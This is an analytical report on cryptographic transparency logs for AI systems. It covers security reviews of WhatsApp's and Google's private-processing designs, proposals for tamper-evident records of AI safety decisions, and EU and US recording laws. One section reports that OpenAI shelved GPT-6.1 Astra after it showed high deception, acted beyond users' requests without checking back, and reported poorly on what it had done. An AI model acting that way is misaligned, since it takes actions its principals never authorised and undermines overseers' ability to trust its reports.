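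Phones also accepted entries of any age. If Meta had fixed a security hole in a program, an insider could have kept running the old version, because phones would still have accepted its genuine log entry. When NCC Group checked again in April 2025, every type of entry expired after 90 days. Trail of Bits' final report gives a limit of three weeks for the basic server software.

A server needs the date to enforce such a limit, but it gets the date from the machine's operator, who might lie. Meta's servers now also receive the time from the user's phone and use the later of the two, so an operator can't evade the limit by setting the clock back.

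Finding 23 was that a server's main service could start even after its prompts or weights had failed a check. When a server loaded these files, a small program compared them with the digests that Cloudflare had signed. The server's start-up instructions were set to run this program before the main service, but they didn't make the main service depend on the result. When the Trail of Bits consultants altered a file to test this, the checking program printed an error and the main service still started.

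NCC Group found a similar fault in the phone app. The app verified Cloudflare's proof if the server sent one, but continued without a proof if the server didn't. Developers had already noted in a code comment that this exception needed to be removed. The app now ends the connection if the proof is missing, and the server won't start if a file fails its check.

WhatsApp copies Certificate Transparency most closely in refusing unlogged items, but that refusal didn't work reliably before these fixes. Nobody could have found the faults by reading Cloudflare's log, because they were in the software that was supposed to check it. Hess and colleagues recommend tests that supply an altered file and pass only if the server or the phone rejects it.

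### Two folders with one digest

Prompts and weights go into the log as folders of files. Meta's software hashed each file's contents, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, joined them and hashed the result. The file names affected the order but were not hashed themselves.

Hess and colleagues show the consequence with two short prompts:

| | File name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Folder A | summarize_long_conversations.json | LONG PROMPT |
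| | summarize_short_conversations.json | SHORT PROMPT |
| Folder B | ignored.json | LONG PROMPT |
| | summarize_long_conversations.json | SHORT PROMPT |

In both folders the long prompt comes first alphabetically, so both have the digest

SHA-256(SHA-256(LONG PROMPT) followed by SHA-256(SHORT PROMPT)).

A server that loaded folder B would use the short prompt for long conversations, and its digest would still match the log entry for folder A.

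Mixing up two legitimate prompts would do little harm. The consultants were more concerned that someone could include a harmful file under a name the server never uses, so that reviewers would pay it little attention, and then rename it. Meta replied that these files can't contain code the server would run, and that its internal controls make such a swap harder. The suggested fix is to pack the folder into a single archive that preserves the file names and log the archive's digest.

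Hess and colleagues contradict themselves about whether Meta made this repair. Their executive summary lists the finding as resolved, but the detailed entry and appendix F, which reports the fix review, mark it unresolved. A table in the summary also counts three unresolved low-severity findings, which is correct only if this is one of them. The finding was therefore almost certainly unresolved in August 2025. In April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but that group may not include a finding rated low.

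If Meta still computes digests this way, the log is weaker evidence about prompts than it seems. A regulator who demanded the March prompts could confirm that Meta had handed over the right texts in the right order, but not which text the server had used for which job. At the time of the two firms' reviews, Meta planned to let outside companies examine prompts and weights under confidentiality agreements. Under its October 2026 rules, Meta keeps both internal, so outsiders have only the digest.

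NCC Group's Google review describes a milder case of the same mistake. Google identifies a set of signing keys by joining three values with spaces and computing a digest of the result. If the values can contain spaces, "alice bob" and "charlie" produce the same text as "alice" and "bob charlie", and so the same digest. The consultants thought the effect was minimal.

### A history that Cloudflare could rewrite

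Each numbered entry in Cloudflare's log is independent of the one before it. Suppose one researcher downloads entry 500 in March, and a second downloads the whole log in June to check it. Cloudflare could give the second researcher a different entry 500, also with a valid signature. The researchers would discover this only if they compared entry 500, so they would have to compare every entry to be sure their copies matched.

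Hess and colleagues suggest including each state of the log in the next. If *T*ₙ is the digest of the new file at step *n*, the log's digest at that step would be

*D*ₙ = SHA-256(*D*ₙ₋₁ followed by *T*ₙ).

Changing entry 500 would change *D*₅₀₀ and every digest after it, so the researchers could check that their whole histories matched by comparing only the latest 32-byte digest.

A chain like this is slower to check than a Merkle tree. Someone who has saved *D*₅₀₀ and wants to confirm that *D*₁₀₀₀ extends it would need the 500 file digests added since, whereas a consistency proof for a tree of 1,000 entries contains at most 11 digests. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend a Merkle tree in the long term. Neither structure prevents a split view, so somebody would still have to compare the latest digests that different users receive.

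The consultants rated this finding informational because the terms of the review excluded collusion between Meta and Cloudflare. The rating therefore gives little idea of how serious the weakness would be if they colluded. Meta replied that an attack would need both companies, and promised that future versions would rely on cryptographic checks instead of trust in a third party. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in its October 2026 revision, still describes a simple log without a Merkle tree.

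Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contractual duties are to Meta, not to WhatsApp's users, so users are relying on Cloudflare's concern for its reputation. They also call some of Meta's terminology "slightly misleading", because its documents referred to "inclusion proofs" when the app was only checking a signature on a digest. Trail of Bits calls the log a "public append-only ledger" in its executive summary, although it explains in finding 27 how Cloudflare could replace old entries.

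### Programs that nobody outside could rebuild

A researcher can use the log to confirm that a program is the one Meta registered, but must still work out whether it does what Meta says it does. Checking this is much easier with the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it. Meta planned to publish the server software in compiled form, and nobody outside the company could rebuild it. Hess and colleagues write that changing a single instruction could create a back door.

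Meta had difficulty checking the software too. Its engineers compiled some components by hand, so one engineer could have altered a component without leaving a record for colleagues to review. The review required only that somebody would probably find malicious code eventually, not that inserting it be impossible. The original arrangement failed that standard because the consultants thought such a change would probably never be found.

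Meta has since automated the process, so each component now comes from recorded source code or must match a recorded digest. It has replaced its own software for running the language model with vLLM, an open-source program. As of the final report, Meta was still working towards builds that outsiders could repeat. The consultants also wanted Meta to have engineers from two separate teams approve each new digest and to set a fixed limit, as Apple does, on the delay between logging a program and publishing it.

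Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest that Meta leave copies of any prompts and weights it wants to keep secret with a third party, so that an investigator could establish exactly what the servers had run if anyone later raised concerns. They also want outside firms to follow a fixed procedure when examining these files, particularly if the reviews are to be repeated.

### NCC Group's review of Google

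Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute in 2025, including 15 on the public summary. Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings, none rated above medium. They comment separately on T-Log, the internal log in which Google tracks approved software, and say they did not examine its cryptography exhaustively.

They worked from Google's instructions for auditors and noticed several gaps:

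- The instructions didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was genuine, so an auditor who followed them would have approved software signed with any key.
- The worked example skipped the step of confirming that entries were in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
- The checking tool could display invalid input as if it had passed, and reported no error. Google says it has fixed this.
- It wasn't clear whether the log covered all the configuration files that might affect security.

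The last gap is that the log may be incomplete. If it records only programs, and a setting can turn off a protection, an auditor might approve the right program running with the wrong setting. The consultants also found the process cumbersome for anyone unfamiliar with Google's systems and recommended a single automated tool and regular spot checks.

The reviewers conclude overall that Google has protected users' data well from outsiders and dishonest employees, but could still expose it if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". No log could remove that power from Google, which designs the chips, but a log might help outsiders notice if Google used it.

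If the phone accepted only publicly logged software, as it does in Apple's and WhatsApp's systems, Google would have to either log any altered program or tamper with its own hardware. The consultants make a similar point about Google's plan to let experts inspect attestations. Even if a court ordered Google and one of the companies relaying its traffic to identify a user together, the consultants expect the plan would probably make this detectable.

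### How far to trust a paid review

The WhatsApp reviews overlapped in time and both teams had the source code, but neither found every problem. Trail of Bits' 28 findings don't include the app accepting a missing proof, and NCC Group's 21 don't include the missing file names or the server starting after a failed check. A third team would probably have found more, and Hess and colleagues warn readers not to treat their list as comprehensive.

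The firms also gave the same faults different severity ratings. Trail of Bits rated the failure to check the log's name high, while NCC Group rated it low. NCC Group rated the problem of entries that never expired medium and listed it among its most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational. A customer who read only one report could be misled about which problem was more urgent.

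The reviewers could not check every part of the systems. Neither firm examined Cloudflare's own software, although every WhatsApp user depends on it. At Google, the consultants lacked permission to test for themselves whether crashed programs saved users' data. Google's staff instead shared a screen to show them what happened, and the consultants had to trust Google's tools.

A review also goes out of date. In 2025 Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that someone who manipulated WhatsApp's language model could at worst make it produce a wrong summary, because the model had no access to sensitive functions. Meta has since let the model write search queries that leave the protected environment, so their conclusion doesn't cover the current service.

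Meta and Google paid for the reviews, and Trail of Bits published its report at Meta's request. A company that disliked a report might keep it private, much as a developer might hide a bad test result. Logging could work as a remedy for both. If the company logged each review when it hired the firm, readers could ask about any report that was never published.

### If the entries were safety records

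Suppose a developer logs a folder of results from a cyberattack test, using digests like those in finding 19. The file released_model.json contains a score of 41, and withdrawn_model.json contains 18. A year later criminals use the released model, and a court asks for the folder. The developer renames released_model.json to earlier_draft.json, and withdrawn_model.json to released_model.json. The scores are still in the same order, so the digest still matches the log, but the released model now appears to have scored 18.

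To prevent this, the digest would have to cover each file's name as well as its contents. An even safer design would put the tested model's digest, the test's name and the date inside each record, so that the record's meaning didn't depend on a file name.

Faults like those in WhatsApp's checks would matter wherever software acts on a safety record, for instance if an app refused to use a model without a logged test result. The app would have to confirm that the result came from the right log, applied to that model and was recent enough, and reject the model if any check failed. The app should stop accepting a result once it is too old, but the log should keep the entry because a court may need it long afterwards.

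No app checks most safety records, so their value depends on whether people can trust the log years later. WhatsApp's users mainly need to know which software is running now, but a court investigating an accident needs to know what the developer wrote before it happened. By then, the developer and a log operator it pays may both have reasons to want a different entry. For safety records, the missing link between states of the log would therefore deserve a much higher rating than "informational".

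## Recording safety decisions inside AI companies

A safety decision is a developer's choice to train, release, restrict or withhold a model based on its risks. If a released model later causes an accident, a court will want to know what the managers had read when they approved it and which rules applied that day. One dated log entry could link the model, the test results, the rules and the approval.

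A research group has built a small tool that does part of this, and an Internet-Draft proposes a common format. OpenAI already writes down why it accepts a model's risks, but its published rule for these records doesn't mention a digest or an outside log.

### What one entry would hold

Suppose a developer tests how much a model helps with cyberattacks, gets a score of 41 out of 100, and approves the release on 14 May. The entry might look like this:

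| Part | Example | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, system prompt and safeguards that the company tested together | A digest |
| Test results | The full results, including the score of 41 | A commitment |
| Rule | Version 3 of the company's safety framework, which allows release below 50 | The framework and its digest |
| Decision | Release to paying customers, with a review after 90 days | The text |
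| Reasons | A memo that includes any objections from staff | A commitment |
| Signatures | The head of safety and the chief executive | Their roles |
| Time | 14 May, 16:20 | The time |

The entry needs the limit as well as the score. Otherwise, a company with a limit of 40 could see a score of 41, raise the limit to 50 and later describe the release as routine. If the company had logged version 3 before the score, the order of the entries would show that, although the company could still have run the test privately beforehand.

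The timestamp gives only the latest possible date for the decision. If witnesses signed a root containing the entry at 17:00, the entry existed by then, but the managers may have decided weeks earlier. Similarly, a signature shows that someone used the head of safety's key, but not that the head of safety read the results.

### Approvals and waivers beside the technical records

Companies that use language models often keep technical records in engineering tools and approvals in email. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose putting both in one log. Software would record events such as the start of a training run, a test score or a changed prompt. People would add three kinds of entry:

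- An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a release or a wider rollout.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation states that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete.

Each entry names the person responsible, the reasons, the model or dataset concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents. A waiver could be especially revealing after an accident because it shows that managers knowingly set aside one of their own controls.

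In one example from Ojewale and colleagues' paper, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could search the chatbot's log entries to see which version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved its release to more customers. They would still have to interview staff to find out why it gave the bad advice. For companies that train their own models, Ojewale and colleagues also propose logging approvals to begin large training runs, exceptions for particular data sources and decisions about release.

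A working version is available as an open-source Python library. A few extra lines in a training script make it record settings and scores automatically, and a compliance officer can enter an approval, waiver or attestation by answering prompts on a command line. All entries go into one file, and each entry's digest also covers the previous entry's digest, as in the chain that Trail of Bits recommended for WhatsApp's log. A checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

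A chain alone can't show whether anyone has cut the log short, though Ojewale and colleagues say this check would. If a company deleted the last 20 of 1,000 entries, including an awkward waiver, the other 980 would still match. An auditor would notice only if they had the digest of a deleted entry from another source. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes a more elaborate tool, but its threat model explicitly excludes replacing the log with an older valid copy. The Python library keeps its file on the company's own machine, so the company could also rebuild the whole chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sending digests to an outside timestamping service or transparency log, which would deal with both problems for any entry whose digest had already been sent.

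The library is a proof of concept. The paper reports no speed measurements and leaves it to later field experiments to test whether people behave differently when they know such a log exists.

### A draft format for governance records

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a standard format for an organisation's register of its AI systems. Lawrence Reilly, of a consulting company in Florida, submitted this Internet-Draft on 16 August 2026, and it expires on 17 February 2027. It is an individual submission, so it has no standing at the IETF. It refers to seven other drafts, all by Reilly, and relies on some of them for important steps.

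The public can read some facts about each system, such as its purpose and how closely people supervise it. The register stores each remaining field as a separate cryptographic commitment, so a company can reveal one field to a regulator without revealing the others. Each commitment also covers the field's name, so the company can't pass off one field's contents as another's. This was possible with the file names in WhatsApp's prompt folders.

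The organisation adds a governance event record when a system is evaluated, has an incident, is suspended, returns to service or is permanently withdrawn. An evaluation record includes the outcome and the digest of the report. The organisation never edits old entries; it corrects them by adding new ones.

The register's operator sends the latest digest in the chain to an outside timestamping service and an independent archive at least once a day. Reilly expects organisations to keep these records for ten years or more. A digest function could become unsafe in that time, so Reilly also sets out how to continue the chain with a new function.

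The draft also deals with completeness, by having the operator sign a periodic statement of what the register is supposed to cover. For an AI developer, the statement might say that:

- the register covers every model above a certain size that the company or its subsidiaries train,
- staff look for unregistered models by checking the computing bills each month,
- they don't check computers rented by individual research teams,
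- the register contained 14 active systems on 30 June.

If an employee later revealed a 15th model on the company's own machines, the signed statement would be evidence against the company. A model trained on a team's rented computers would not contradict the statement, because the company had declared that gap. Reilly concedes that the statement can't detect an omission. The draft advises readers to compare the register with independent evidence, such as spending and network traffic, and to treat it as weak evidence of completeness if it relies on staff to declare their own systems.

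The format would need changes before a frontier developer could use it for safety decisions. It defines an AI system as one that an organisation has deployed, and none of its event types covers a decision to release or withhold a model. The register also lists a responsible role for each system instead of a person, because Reilly worries that it could be used for surveillance of employees. A court would need the company's staff records to find out who held the role at the time.

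### What OpenAI puts in writing

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out who makes the company's safety decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. A log entry could record each of these steps with a separate signature.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This record closely resembles the memo in the example entry. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage that it will publish the record or a cryptographic commitment to it. Without either, outsiders couldn't tell whether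 someone had revised the record after an accident.

The memo matters because someone who had only the test scores could not reconstruct the decision. Under the framework, the finding that a model has reached a risk threshold is a "holistic judgment" that also takes into account experts' opinions and the quality of the tests.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would first acknowledge the change publicly. A log would show whether OpenAI made that acknowledgement before releasing a model under the adjusted requirements.

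OpenAI sometimes announces a decision almost immediately. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. This matters because a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI controls the web page and could change its text or date, so proving what the page originally said would require a copy kept by someone else.

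The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) keeps copies of an OpenAI page about the newer framework, with a digest of each. It compared the copies of 18 and 21 July, then those of 21 July and 11 August, and gives the same digest for 21 July both times. It reported both changes as updates to the framework, although OpenAI had only changed the page's links to recent articles. ConductAtlas counted eight sentences on the page, while the framework runs to about 20 pages, so it was probably copying the announcement. If so, OpenAI could have changed a risk threshold in the framework without altering the digest. A signed digest of the framework itself, in a log run by another organisation, would let readers check whether the framework had changed.

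Meta already logs digests of the weights and prompts it uses for WhatsApp with Cloudflare, but those entries don't record why anyone approved them.

| Feature | Ojewale and colleagues' library | Reilly's draft | OpenAI's frameworks and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Only if someone outside keeps a digest | Yes, with outside timestamps | No |
| Independent operator | No, a file on the company's machine | Possible, not required | No |
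| Public reading | No, the company exports what it chooses | Some fields, with the rest as commitments | Yes, but not the internal memos |
| Defence against split views | None | Latest digests go to an outside archive | None, though trackers keep copies |
| Refusal of unlogged items | Suggested for high-risk systems | No | No |
| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | Auditors and staff who know the system | Auditors with independent evidence | Staff and auditors with access |

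### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model would have gone into ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says it was meant to do more complex work with less human help. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. OpenAI confirmed this later that day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

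The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports Jain as saying that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and the other of reporting what it had done.

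These accounts leave it unclear what standard the model had to meet. OpenAI may require each model to do at least as well as the last one, or it may have a fixed threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't settle the question. It describes the abilities of a model that might escape human control, including deception, but gives no score for them and calls most of those descriptions exploratory.

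Suppose OpenAI had logged its limits, the test results and the decision as it went along, with the confidential parts as commitments. If it later opened them, outsiders could have checked several things:

| Question | What the log could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI decide? | That the decision existed before the newspaper's report | Whether managers had decided earlier |
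| What was the bar? | The limit that OpenAI had logged before the results | Whether the limit was a sensible one |
| How did the model do? | Whether the scores match what OpenAI told reporters | Whether the tests measure deception well, or whether OpenAI left others out |
| Who decided? | Which roles signed, and whether the leaders followed the advisory group | Whether commercial reasons also played a part |
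| Did the model come out later under another name? | Whether a later model has the same digest, if an auditor can compute it | Whether a retrained model still has the fault |

The last question is hard because any further training changes the digest, even if it leaves the model's behaviour almost the same. A different digest would therefore be poor evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

A log would probably be more useful for releases than for cancellations. Withholding a model for safety reasons can make a company look careful, whereas a company that releases one despite a bad result has more reason to keep the result private. Releases are also easier to record completely, because servers could be set to load only weights with a logged approval, as WhatsApp's servers load only weights signed by Cloudflare. A shelved model never reaches those servers, so this check would not record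 its cancellation.

To include shelved models, a log would have to record models before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally. If OpenAI logged every model at that point, a model it later shelved would have an entry but no release, and outsiders could ask what had happened.

### Candour, lawsuits and secrets

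People who expect a judge to read a memo may leave out their doubts and discuss them on the phone instead, so the log would preserve a polished account of the decision. One remedy is to have software log the test results before the managers meet, as the Python library does with training scores. A memo that ignored a bad result already in the log would then count against the people who wrote it, although the log would still miss any conversation that nobody wrote down.

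Company lawyers could object that a signed waiver would help anyone who sues the company. But OpenAI already writes justifications for accepting risks, and a court might obtain those with or without a log. The log mainly stops the company from changing them unnoticed. It could also help a company that had acted reasonably, by proving that a danger which seems obvious after an accident didn't appear in the results its managers saw. A company worried about lawsuits might still write less down. Legislators could offset this by giving some legal protection to companies that keep full records, as Werbach proposes for people who register AI agents in detail.

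Reilly's draft allows an organisation to destroy a field's contents and random value to comply with privacy law, after which nobody can open the commitment. The organisation must add an entry naming the field, the time and the grounds. If such a company misused this procedure to destroy a safety memo, the public would know that the memo had existed and that the company had destroyed it, but the court would not have the memo. A log of safety decisions would need a rule against destroying records while anyone could still bring a claim.

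Commitments can protect most trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest that companies that won't share their logs publish a signed reference to an entry with a few harmless details. The timing of entries can still reveal information, because rivals and reporters would infer from a burst of suspensions that something had gone wrong. Reilly suggests hiding this by adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule, although this makes the dates less precise. If OpenAI had logged its decisions only on the last day of each month, the entry for GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared on 30 September, two days after the newspaper's report, and could not have shown whether the company made its decision before the report.

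## What laws and bills require to be recorded

Laws now require some of the safety records that OpenAI writes. China has made companies file details of their algorithms since 2022. The European Union has required documents about the most capable AI models since August 2025, and California has made large developers publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

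These laws differ in what companies must record, who keeps the record, who may read it and how long it must be kept. They differ much less in whether anyone could detect a later change to the record. They mostly rely on companies and officials not to alter records, and some punish companies that give false information.

### Six months of logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest logging rules to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others do sensitive work listed in the act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or helping the police. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it uses a frontier model.

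The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically for as long as it is in use. It mostly leaves the choice of events to the provider, the company that develops the system, but the logs must help people notice risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The rule is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match.

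The provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. According to the act's text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, an authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons, and must then keep them confidential. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale.

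Suppose a recruitment tool rejects an applicant in January, and she learns in September that it may have discriminated against her. The documents kept for ten years would describe how the tool was meant to work. The log of what it did with her application might have been deleted after six months, although a regulator could argue that this was too short for a recruitment tool.

A 2026 amendment to the act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. This applies to the systems the office supervises itself, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. A provider that kept logs for only six months would have deleted them four and a half years before the deadline for imposing a fine.

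None of these articles requires a way to tell whether a log has been changed. The act does require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover a provider editing its own log. As worded, Article 12 would allow a provider to keep its log in an ordinary text file that any of its engineers could rewrite.

Technical standards could be stricter than the act itself. Standards bodies have been working on several for the act, including ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. But a company that follows an official European standard is only presumed to comply with the law, and it may show compliance in another way. A clause on tamper evidence in such a standard would therefore encourage providers to make their logs tamper-evident but would not require it.

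### A postponement to 2027 and 2028

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the European Union published an amendment postponing them. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

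Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could go on selling the same design for years without having to keep these logs. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, whether or not they change.

### The public database of high-risk systems

The act also creates an EU-wide database of AI systems. Under *Article 49*, providers must register the high-risk systems listed in Annex III before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only officials can read. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

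The Commission controls the database, and the European Commission's *Article 71* requires the rest of it to be public and machine-readable. Providers write their own entries. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, an entry includes:

- the provider's name and contact details,
- the system's trade name and purpose,
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works,
- whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled,
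- a copy of the provider's declaration that the system complies with the act.

The list doesn't include test scores or a digest of the software.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the supplier, much as a browser refuses unlogged certificates. Private companies have no such duty, so they could keep using an unregistered recruitment tool that government customers would have to drop. Without a digest, an official can't tell whether the software in use is the registered version.

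Providers must keep their entries "up to date", but neither Article 71 nor Annex VIII requires the database to show earlier versions. A provider could register a tool for ranking job applicants and, after a complaint, change the stated purpose to "assisting" recruiters. The Commission may well keep the old wording, but the public would have to trust the Commission's account of it. Since the data is machine-readable, a university could download it every night and compare the copies. It would then be doing part of a monitor's job, but without signed roots it couldn't prove that its copies were genuine.

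The 2026 amendment also reduced what the public can learn about systems that do work listed in Annex III but that their providers have decided are not high-risk. A provider can decide this if certain conditions are met, and it must still register the system and name the condition it relies on. It no longer has to summarise its reasons in the registration or list the countries where it sold the system. It must still write its reasons down, but only authorities can ask to see them. Article 49 still requires the deleted list of countries for some police and border systems, apparently because the drafters missed a cross-reference.

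The dates are also inconsistent. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in the fifth. On a literal reading, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. The ban on authorities using unregistered systems is in the third section, so it was postponed too.

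### General-purpose models are not in the database

The AI Act does not require developers to register general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlies chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database states that only the high-risk systems in Annex III and systems whose providers have claimed the exemption have to be registered. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, it has to register the tool, but the model's developer does not have to register the model.

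Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to notify the Commission. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold McKernon and colleagues suggested for their registry. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks from the day the model meets the threshold, or from the day the developer knows it will. This period can therefore begin before training ends, whereas McKernon and colleagues would ask for a filing only before public release.

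The notification must show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it.

The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. This list would be the EU's nearest equivalent to a public registry of frontier models. But Article 52 doesn't specify what information the list must include about each model, and the article has no counterpart to the rule that stops authorities from using unregistered systems.

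### Reports under the Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess the risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. A developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying, according to the copy of the act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

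Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a framework that explains how it manages severe risks, and a report on each model that covers its tests, its safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Incident reports have separate deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The developer keeps its documents on the model for at least ten years after release and its incident records for at least five. The AI Office reads all of this in confidence. The public gets summaries of the framework and the model reports only as far as needed to deal with the risks.

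The code also asks developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and the reasons for some of their choices. This resembles the log of safety decisions that researchers have proposed, except that developers don't have to keep the information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. If a model released in 2026 caused an accident in 2028, the developer could put together its account of the decision to release it afterwards. The office could compare this account with the original model report, but would have no dated record of the discussions behind that report.

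The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will talk to developers first, as it has done since 2025.

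The AI Office holds its own copy of each model report, so a developer can't secretly rewrite one after an accident, as it could if the only copy were on its own server. Outsiders still have to trust the office, because the act doesn't require it to publish a commitment to each report when it arrives.

### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

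Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send it a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These confidential filings are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office is due to publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027.

The public part of this system largely excludes a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company must publish a report only when it releases a model. The quarterly summary would cover the model if the company had used it internally and assessed the risks of that use, but only state officials would see the summary.

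If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore raise a limit that its new model had just exceeded, release the model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The change would become public, which was not guaranteed before, but customers would already be using the model.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. During that time, a developer could replace a redacted passage with a more cautious one before giving the full text to an investigator, and the published document would not reveal the change. A published cryptographic commitment to the full text would reveal it, but SB 53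 doesn't require one. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. They would have had to keep those records, and a dated history of changes to their safety plans, while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. No other American law or bill comes as close to requiring an audit trail, although developers would have kept the trail themselves.

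Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of the text with wording modelled on SB 53. The amendments seem to have removed the duty to keep repeatable test records. Developers must still publish frameworks. They must also report safety incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Large developers must file an ownership statement with the office, so New York will have a register of companies but not of models.

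ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. The third is presumably Illinois, whose SB 315 resembles the other two states' laws.

### Federal orders, drafts and blueprints

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters above a certain size. As McKernon and colleagues summarise it, companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. No model was known to exceed the training threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

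Three new federal texts appeared in early June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes Trump's executive order on advanced AI as focused on voluntary clearance of models before release. Because the administration declined to publish its voluntary framework for developers, outsiders can't tell what developers submit or how long the government keeps it. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. A public list of the models the government has reviewed, with dates and outcomes, would answer part of that complaint without revealing technical secrets.

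Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Act therefore does not yet require anyone to record anything.

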